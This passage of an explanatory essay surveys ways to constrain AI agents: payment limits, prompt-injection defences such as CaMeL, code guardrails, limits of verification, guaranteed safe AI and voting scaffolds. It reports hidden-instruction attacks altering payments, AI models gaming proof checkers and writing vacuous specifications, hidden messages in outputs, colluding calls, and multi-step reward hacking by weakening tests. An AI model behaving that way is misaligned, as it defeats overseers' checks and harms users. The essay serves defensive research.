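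*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports failures of this kind in tests that forced a model to attempt harmful actions. Each test paired a user's task with an attack, and in 18 of the 609 pairings the attack succeeded despite the enforced rules. Two of these attacks altered a scheduled payment, which the software allowed because the user's own task called for the same type of change.

The limits still cap the damage. If nobody noticed the fraud, the company could lose up to $730,000 in a year, all of it to approved payees. That would be a serious loss for a small firm, but the maximum no longer depends on how the model behaves. If the agent controlled a chemical plant, a single permitted action might be catastrophic, and a limit on each action would help much less.

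### What the restrictions cost

Every restriction can also block useful work. The payment agent cannot pay a $600 bill, or pay an honest new supplier until someone adds the supplier to the list. Researchers have measured such losses mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and email in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. An email can then supply text for a summary but cannot add a payment to the plan. CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared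 with 84 percent for an unprotected agent.

CaMeL is also slow. In a test of 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds for CaMeL and 6.3 seconds for an unprotected agent. ToolFence's own design averaged 10.3 seconds because it uses ordinary code to approve expected actions and calls a model only for the others.

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and it can lower task completion by much more than seven percentage points. In *SPA* (2026), turning it on reduced task completion from 53 to 29 percent, while successful attacks fell only from 0.4 percent to zero. Most users would reject that trade-off, but it might be reasonable where one successful attack could be catastrophic. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a better arrangement of agents and tools can recover only part of the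 lost usefulness. Recovering the rest would require good rules for when to release protected data.

*NOMOS* (2026) translates a written policy into checks on each use of a tool and verifies those checks in advance. The checks lowered ordinary task completion by 8.3 percentage points, a difference of only four runs out of 48. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools at the start of a task, reduced completion by 20.8 points and still let 11.8 percent of attacks succeed.

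Even simple checks can help. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied symbolic guardrails, which are checks written in ordinary code. One check stops an airline's agent from cancelling a flight that has already departed. They gathered 126 requirements for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 percent. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

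Without the guardrails, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 percent of tasks, even though their instructions contained the rules. With the guardrails, the software rejected every such action, and the agents completed more tasks:

| Design | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% |
| *SPA*, information-flow control | 53% | 29% |
| *NOMOS* | 79% | 71% |
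| Symbolic guardrails, airline, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Symbolic guardrails, airline, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Symbolic guardrails, car assistant, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Symbolic guardrails, medical records, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The two airline gains are small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because a blocked agent is told why and can try again instead of finishing with the wrong result. Following the rules in these tests was also part of doing the job correctly, whereas information-flow control may block data the agent legitimately needs.

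The benefit may shrink as models improve. *Environment Steering* (2026) found that checks on data flow raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 percent, but blocked some safe actions by one model that was already nearly perfect. When a model rarely makes mistakes, the checks have little to correct and can still lower its success by blocking safe actions.

The other 26 percent of the requirements, such as rules about tone, common sense and not inventing information, are harder to put into code. For instance, an airline might tell its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in many ways. Hong and colleagues point out that code could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That would make the rule enforceable, but it would fail customers who asked in other words.

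Hong and colleagues could do this analysis only for agents with a specific job. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 61 percent had no stated requirements, and 24 percent had only vague goals such as refusing anything "unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had precise rules that applied across tasks. The 74 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much could be enforced in code for a general-purpose agent.

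### Why no guardrail can be exact

Two sets of theorems from November 2026 address the harder case in which an agent writes and runs its own programs. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no guardrail can block all programs that behave in a given dangerous way without also blocking others.

Suppose a perfect guardrail existed, and an agent gave it this program: "Do calculation C, and if it ever finishes, delete the hospital's records." The program is dangerous exactly when C finishes, so the guardrail could determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, which means a perfect guardrail can't exist.

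*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but the program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it would require solving a famous open problem.

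A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also refuses some safe ones. Refusing everything would do, but it would make the agent useless. Pérez-Acle describes what a useful guardrail needs in terms of three sets of programs:

programs it must allow ⊆ programs it does allow ⊆ safe programs

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A guardrail that always reaches a verdict is possible if and only if some middle set fits between the other two and a program can always determine whether something belongs to that middle set. Linux already uses such a guardrail to check small programs called eBPF extensions before they run in the kernel. It rejects any extension it cannot prove safe.

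Each safe program that the guardrail rejects is work the agent cannot do, and how much work is lost this way depends on the check. Pérez-Acle measured a very crude check, which rejects any program containing the forbidden operation even if the program never reaches it. On small artificial models of programs, it admitted 71.9 percent of the safe ones when the models had three states and 47.3 percent when they had five. Better methods reached a correct verdict on 98.2 percent of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language.

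The theorems guarantee that a guardrail will always exclude some safe programs, but not that it will exclude many useful ones. The exclusions they guarantee may be strange programs that nobody wants to run, such as a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle found that random programs rarely caused this kind of trouble, while programs designed to defeat a particular guardrail always did. In practice, most of the loss probably comes from ordinary, useful programs that are too complicated for the guardrail to analyse.

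A time limit makes the question answerable in principle, because the guardrail can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct check must sometimes take about as long as running the program. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for a whole agent with limited memory. If the memory holds 10 entries and each can take 10 values, a checker that can only watch the agent's choices may have to examine about 10 billion situations. With 20 entries the number is about 10^20, and a language model's memory is far larger.

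None of this affects the payment agent, because its framework only compares a few numbers and looks up a name, and never has to predict what a program will do. The difficulty returns if the list of actions includes "run this code". Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools gives little protection once one of them can run any program. Moon and Varshney warn that a general command line would make their guarantee nearly worthless. A company can still let the agent run code in a sandbox that can affect the outside world only through the payment framework. The framework then checks each payment when the code requests it, so nobody has to predict what the code will do.

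Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In their example, one agent only sends a number, and another acts dangerously only if it receives that number. Payment limits have a similar weakness. If 50 agents each have a $2,000 daily limit, together they can spend $100,000 a day. A shared limit would solve this, but a company can't extend it to agents it doesn't own.

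### How far AI has cut the cost of proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of the whole seL4 proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

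These proofs establish less than seL4's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a processor and of Linux. Within those limits, the programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks. The proofs don't establish that a program does what it is meant to do, so a payment program that sent all the money to the wrong person could have the same proof.

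AI can also write proofs of more demanding properties. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the 4,257 statements in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. Proving a single statement can take an expert days. Claude proved all of them without expert help, along with 217 statements about the standard library of the programming language Rust. Earlier systems had proved between 12 and 48 percent of the statements in mostly easier collections.

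Human experts had already proved the Iris statements and published their work, so Claude may have seen some of the answers in training. It also proved 72 statements that nobody had yet transferred to a different proof system, which is somewhat better evidence of skill. In all these cases, people had already decided what to prove.

An AI's mistakes in a proof matter little. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI tries again. Kan and colleagues allowed up to 30 attempts per statement. They also had to block some ways of cheating, such as marking an unfinished proof as finished or adding the desired conclusion as an assumption.

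Passing the checker does not show that the statement was worth proving. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, on its own, made them easier to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly find that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus both work for a company that sells verification, but Moon and Varshney's experience supports their finding.

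Moon and Varshney had AI models write both the specifications for their agents and the proofs. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and the checker took only a few seconds for each part of the program. To stop the models from writing specifications that merely described what the code already did, Moon and Varshney hid the code from them while they wrote the safety rules. The researchers also rejected any specification that still passed after they deliberately damaged the proof.

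For comparison, they repeated the runs without hiding the code. One of the agents searched documents, but the template for the safety rules had no field for searches. The AI left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field applied to nothing and was automatically true. The specification passed every test and the checker accepted the proof, but nothing was monitoring the agent's searches. Moon and Varshney propose another test to confirm that each rule applies to something the agent can do.

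## Proofs about effects in the world

A company can prove that its payment agent never spends more than $2,000 a day, but this does not prove that the payments are harmless. Some researchers hope to extend proofs about software's behavior to cover its effects in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach guaranteed safe AI.

One approach to guaranteeing an AI system's safety has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, or how unlikely they must be. Before an output takes effect, a verifier uses the world model to check that it meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens in the model, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate that gets closer to such a limit with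 more computing.

The AI system can be a huge network that nobody understands, because the proof can be about its output alone. But the trusted base now includes the world model as well as the specification. If either is wrong, a harmful action can pass with a valid proof.

### A power-grid controller

Suppose an AI system sets the hourly output of a city's local power station. Two lines bring in the rest of the city's electricity, and each can carry 600 megawatts. The operator wants the chance of a blackout to stay below 10^-9 per hour. These numbers are invented, and a real grid has thousands of lines.

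The world model puts the city's demand in the next hour between 700 and 900 megawatts, but assigns no probabilities within that range. It gives each line a one in 100,000 chance of failing during the hour. If one line fails, the other has to carry all the imported power.

1. The AI proposes running the local station at 200 megawatts, because imported power is cheaper.
2. The verifier finds a case in which this plan fails. If demand is 900 megawatts and one line is down, the other has to carry 700, which is too much. The verifier rejects the plan.
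3. The AI proposes 300 megawatts instead. Imports are now at most 600, which one line can carry, so a blackout would require both lines to fail. The model puts the chance of that at 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, and the verifier accepts the plan.
4. While the plan runs, a monitor compares the measured demand with the model. If demand rises above 900 megawatts, a simpler backup controller takes over, as in the Simplex pattern.
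5. The next hour needs a new proof. If no plan passes in time, the backup takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitor and backup, and they point out that a proof covering a short period is easier to find. They would also treat human behaviour as the example treats demand. The model lists everything people might do, rather than predicting what each person will do, and the proof has to hold for all of it.

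This caution costs money. If the operator knew only that demand would be between 600 and 1,000 megawatts, the local station would have to produce 400 megawatts instead of 300, even on days when demand turned out to be low.

Proofs are harder to find when a neural network adjusts the controls continuously. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann (2026) accepts that a conventional proof of such a grid's stability may be infeasible. One alternative is to find a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the grid is from its normal operating point, and show that its value always falls. Similarly, a ball rolling around in a bowl settles at the bottom because it keeps losing energy. An AI system can search for a Lyapunov function, and a small trusted program can check whether it works.

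The bound of 10^-10 in the example also depends on the two lines failing independently. If a storm brings down both lines once a century, every step of the proof is still valid, but the real risk is about 10^-6 per hour, more than 10,000 times the bound.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the total:

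P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a proof limits the risk to 10^-9, the world model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong in a way that matters, and a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening if it is. The total is

10^-9 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-4

This is 100,000 times the proven bound, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw in the model. Tightening the bound to 10^-12 would make no noticeable difference. To bring the total down to about 10^-9, the operator would need the chance of a flaw to be something like one in 100,000 and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to be something like one in 10,000. It is hard to see what evidence could justify either number.

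Ord and colleagues reason that if the argument for a one-in-a-billion risk estimate is flawed, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher.

A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety case for a power grid would presumably be checked more thoroughly than most papers, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

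"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. In 1954, American weapons designers had the right theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and their bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because two programs used different units. A proof checker can remove most errors of calculation, but it cannot detect that a model omits a physical process such as the lithium-7 reaction.

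Ord and colleagues also describe a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had calculated that the collider had a chance below 2 × 10^-9 per year of producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever have observed that the Earth survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, below 10^-12 per year.

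Dalrymple and colleagues note that the risk of an error in the world model also adds up over time. If the model has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each hourly decision, the guarantee could have up to a 0.9 percent chance of failing each year.

Operators can reduce this extra risk in two ways. One is to add a second argument whose flaws are independent of the first one's. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only 1 of 10,000 cases, and the total risk in the example falls from 10^-4 to about 10^-6. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs showed that independence is hard to achieve. The other way is to make a flaw less dangerous, for example with a monitor and backup. If these prevented 99 percent of the catastrophes caused by a wrong model, they would also cut the total risk to about 10^-6.

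A critic who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues, in a comment on a later defence of the approach, that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The complaint about the word "guaranteed" is fair, but monitoring is still worth having because the guarantee in the formula holds only if the model is right, and the model could be wrong.

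### Biology and the DNA machine

In one of the most detailed critiques of guaranteed safe AI, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs work on symbols and rules, whereas the worst threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, for which nobody has complete rules. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified part of the landing computer's design but had no proof that the rover would land safely.

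Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers already use mathematical models and design rules to build bridges that last for centuries, and that an AI system could prove that its bridge follows those rules. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. This is a strong objection if the AI may be hostile, because the verifier then has to rule out failures that no honest engineer would have thought of.

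The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit for each requested sequence. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

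Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a popular software-testing tool, makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a proof that DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replies that he meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Nora Ammann, who now directs the British programme, proposes a more ambitious test in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that to show a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check that none of its proteins could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This requires modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body.

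| What the proof must show | What people must model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is on an approved list | The machine | Blocks every new sequence until the board approves it |
| No protein helps a virus enter human cells | Interactions between pairs of proteins | Blocks some useful gene therapies, and misses viruses that attack crops |
| The risk of any harmful use is below a limit | Human bodies and what people might do with the product | Nobody knows how to build the model |

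The approved list is feasible because the board makes the biological judgments, but the proof cannot correct the board's mistakes. Ammann's test answers the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough, though she concedes that the test is too hard for now. Many of GPT-6.2's protein designs failed, which showed that predictions about proteins are still unreliable.

Even with the approved list, a buyer would need to confirm that a machine is the one described in the proof. Dickson asks how they would know it has no hidden changes. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and erases the secret keys it needs to operate. Ammann still lists how to tell whether a proof applies to a particular system among the programme's open problems.

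### Does the model need complete data?

A model also needs data on the present state of whatever it describes. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and one of the scientists thought a map of an entire brain was unlikely for decades. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

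Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. A safety proof can use an overapproximation, a model that includes everything that could happen and some things that could not. The demand range in the grid example is an overapproximation, and it is enough to know that demand will not exceed 900 megawatts.

She also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose simulator represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulator was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But this is weak support for a safety bound, because a robot can lose many points and still win, and nobody had proved a limit on the simulator's error.

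The reply is right in principle, but an overapproximation can be too broad to be useful. A model in which a drug might do anything from curing a patient to killing them is certainly correct, but no drug would pass under it. The critic from the workshop finds it laughable to claim that people can build usefully narrow overapproximations for the problems that matter. That is too sweeping, since engineers routinely build them for aircraft and similar machines, but the critic seems right so far about human biology.

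### People and persuasion

People are easier to model in large numbers than individually. A grid operator can reliably bound the demand of a million households without knowing when anyone will boil a kettle. There is no similar bound on what one person may do after reading a message from an AI. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will keep an answer private or put it into a political speech, and that even a true statement can mislead.

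Ammann largely accepts this. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on individual choices that do not average out.

But she intends the approach for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people, so even a technical answer could be dangerous if it carried a hidden message. She therefore requires a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer would be. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

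Few jobs have exactly one right answer, so she would also accept a limit on the number of choices. If the grid controller could choose among 1,024 acceptable plans, each choice could carry up to 10 bits. A day of hourly decisions could then carry up to 240 bits, enough for about 30 letters of text. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain under such rules. That fraction is probably small, though it could include some important engineering and mathematics.

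### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks the three-part design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and examining each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down where regulators and critics can examine them. This is an advantage, although a written assumption can still be false. Someone reading the grid model could ask about storms, whereas the same assumption inside a neural network might never be noticed.

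They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might carry out, while an attacker needs only one that works and can correct mistakes along the way.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model is far too large for today's verification tools. Omohundro agrees, and says this is why he wants the system to supply a proof with each proposed action instead.

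### What happened to the British programme

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success would then help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", guardrails that require a proof before allowing an action.

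The programme originally had three strands: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning to train specialised AI systems to use those tools, and applications. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explained why he had stopped the second phase of the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

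By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director, and in her new plan she called timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Her reasons are that AI is making attacks more dangerous and could also make proofs about software much easier to produce. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which are increasingly connected over the internet. He added that results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

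ARIA cancelled the strand because general AI models were improving faster than expected, so the cancellation is not evidence that guaranteed safe AI fails. The loss of confidence in an agreement is more serious, because a gatekeeper protects the public only from systems whose owners use it, and owners who skip it can act faster and sell more.

By turning to cybersecurity, the programme also moves toward problems for which better world models are available. A firewall's environment is mostly digital messages, which engineers can describe exactly. The plan still includes physical systems, and energy-grid balancing is among the hoped-for benefits. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

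### Where the models are good enough

Useful bounds are most realistic for systems that people designed, whose parts follow known physics and whose important quantities are easy to measure. Software and digital hardware meet these conditions best. Aircraft controls and the hourly scheduling of a power grid can also meet them, over short periods and with a backup. Ammann adds supply chains, which seem harder because a strike or an export ban can suddenly make the model wrong.

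Even good models do not bring failure rates close to the strictest targets. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade. A rate of 0.4 percent per decade, or about 0.04 percent per year, is still about 40,000 times the yearly limit Russell proposes for losing control of AI. For a grid or an aircraft, a proof is best treated as one strong piece of evidence alongside service records and an independent safety system.

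No available model supports a meaningful bound for new medicines, open-ended conversation or most of what a company does. An operator who required such a bound could let an AI suggest a drug for laboratory testing, but not let it give the drug directly to patients. The AI could schedule a factory's machines, but not negotiate with the factory's customers or decide what the factory should make next.

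The workshop critic complains that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for general AI when discussing its importance. Ammann's best answer is that one set of tools could produce many narrow applications that together cover a wide range of uses. Those applications would be useful across much of engineering, but they would not cover work that nobody can specify in advance, which is the work people most want a general agent to do.

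## Splitting work into small checked steps

A company cannot prove that a long, open-ended job will go well, but it may be able to divide the job into steps that are easy to check. A scaffold, the software that assigns the steps and checks the answers, can then make far fewer mistakes than the model it calls.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n - 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

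Other researchers had asked language models to write out the whole solution at once. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and failed with more. One wrong move ruins the solution, so the chance of success shrinks with every move, just as it shrinks with every minute in the constant-hazard model. A language model that gets 99 percent of moves right makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

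Meyerson and colleagues' scaffold, MAKER, makes a separate call for each move. The model receives the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. Each call leaves out the rest of the game, so a long history cannot cause errors.

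For each move, the scaffold samples answers from the model until one is three votes ahead of every other. It discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or not in exactly the required format. About one in ten responses over roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with something like one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. In one long response, the model made an early mistake about which disks it could move, then repeated the same arguments until it reached the length limit.

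The scaffold used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made fewer mistakes per move, but Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using it for the whole task would have cost much more. They acknowledge that a conventional program can easily solve the puzzle, but they chose it to find out whether an unreliable model can follow very long instructions perfectly.

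### How voting reduces errors

Suppose each sample, or response from the model, is right with probability p, independently of the others. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead. Suppose also that all the wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case because different wrong answers would split their votes.

If the right answer wins when the wrong one has w votes, it has w + k votes itself. Any particular sequence of such votes has the probability

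p^(w+k) × (1 - p)^w

Now replace every right vote in the sequence with a wrong one, and every wrong vote with a right one. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins by k votes, and the probability is

p^w × (1 - p)^(w+k)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p/(1 - p))^k, whatever w is. Each way for the right answer to win is therefore (p/(1 - p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the total chances of a right and a wrong result. One answer must eventually win, so these two chances add up to 1. This gives

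chance of a wrong result = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 - p))^k)

If p is 0.99, then p/(1 - p) is 99, and each additional vote of lead makes an error about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
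| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.08 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.10 |

GPT-4.1 mini was right more than 99 percent of the time on these moves, so a lead of three was enough. The scaffold still needed more than three million calls. In general, the expected cost is about

c × s × k / (2p - 1)

where c is the cost of one sample and s is the number of steps. If the scaffold discards some responses, the cost rises in proportion. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. With p at 0.99, a lead of four gives at least a 95 percent chance of completing a million steps, and a lead of six is enough for a billion.

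Keeping the cost down requires small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the scaffold would need a huge number of samples before several agreed. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the task would cost roughly 17,000 times as much as it does with one move per call.

According to the formula, a lead of eight with p at 0.99 would reduce the chance of a wrong step to about 10^-16, well within the earlier budget of 2.7 x 10^-15 per action. But the experiment was one perfect run of about a million moves, which by the rule of three shows with 95 percent confidence only that the scaffold gets fewer than one move in 350,000 wrong. Any stronger claim depends on the formula's assumptions, especially the assumption that errors are independent.

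### Mistakes that every sample shares

Asking again does not help if the model usually misunderstands a step in the same way, because voting selects the model's most common answer. Suppose that on some unusual step the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Sampling until one answer leads by four votes gives the right answer only 16 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of eight lowers that to 4 percent.

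If one step in 100,000 were like this, a million-step task would contain about ten such steps and would almost certainly fail. But ten bad steps in a million would hardly change the average error rate, so developers could easily overlook them when estimating p.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It got no move wrong both times. This is good evidence that the model does not usually fail on the same moves, but a sample this small could miss a few very difficult moves.

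The full run did contain some shared errors. If the errors had been independent, the first two samples would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses removed some of the shared errors, which mattered more than the small improvement in the average error rate.

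The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 votes to settle on the right answer. The software described each peg as a list of disks with the top one last. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the first disk on one list for the top one, and so moved disk 13 onto disk 2. The wrong votes were split between two candidates because some described the resulting position differently. A random test of 10,000 moves would have had only about a 1 percent chance of including this move.

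A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected the wrong move because it breaks the rules of the puzzle. This check is more useful than extra votes because it does not depend on how the model interprets the position. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between samples or using different models, which should make errors less similar. These changes may help, but Knight and Leveson found that even programs written by different people often failed on the same inputs.

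Voting cannot correct bad instructions either. The strategy in the experiment works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, a model that followed it perfectly would build the tower on the middle peg instead of the third, and every vote could be unanimous.

### Work that is harder to divide

The puzzle suited this method unusually well because the researchers already knew how to divide it into steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (finding one), and their main experiment tested only execution. Most valuable work also requires deciding what the steps should be, and a poor plan can fail even if the scaffold carries out every step correctly.

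They also tried a more general scaffold on multiplication. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others solve the parts, and others vote on the proposals and answers. With enough votes, the scaffold solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but people have known for centuries how to break up a multiplication, and nobody has a comparable method for founding a company.

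Voting also requires answers the software can compare. Two correct moves in the puzzle match exactly, but two good replies to an angry customer will probably share few sentences. A scaffold could use another model to check whether two replies mean the same thing, but that model can make mistakes. If there is no single right answer, or if the call lacks a needed fact, agreement may show only that the model tends to give that answer.

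Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps also improve safety. Each model call receives little information and can affect little, so people can audit and isolate it more easily, and the calls have less opportunity to collude against their users. Small models can also handle most of the steps, which avoids some of the dangers of more capable ones. These are real advantages, but a call that receives only one step cannot detect that the whole task is harmful. A model that fills in one line of a chemical order may have no way to tell that the complete order is for a weapon. As with Comprehensive AI Services, the combined system can also pursue a goal that no single part pursues.

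### Rewarding approved steps instead of outcomes

Voting helps with occasional mistakes, but it does not help if training has taught the model to aim for the wrong result. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. It is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, because each step may look harmless. An agent might weaken a test in one step and exploit the weakness in a later one.

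Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

The agent can therefore profit from setting up a trick that pays off later. Farquhar and colleagues replace the second term:

reward now + an overseer's approval now

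The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the results. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful. The agent gains nothing extra by weakening a test unless the overseer approves of the weaker test.

They compared the two kinds of training in three experiments:

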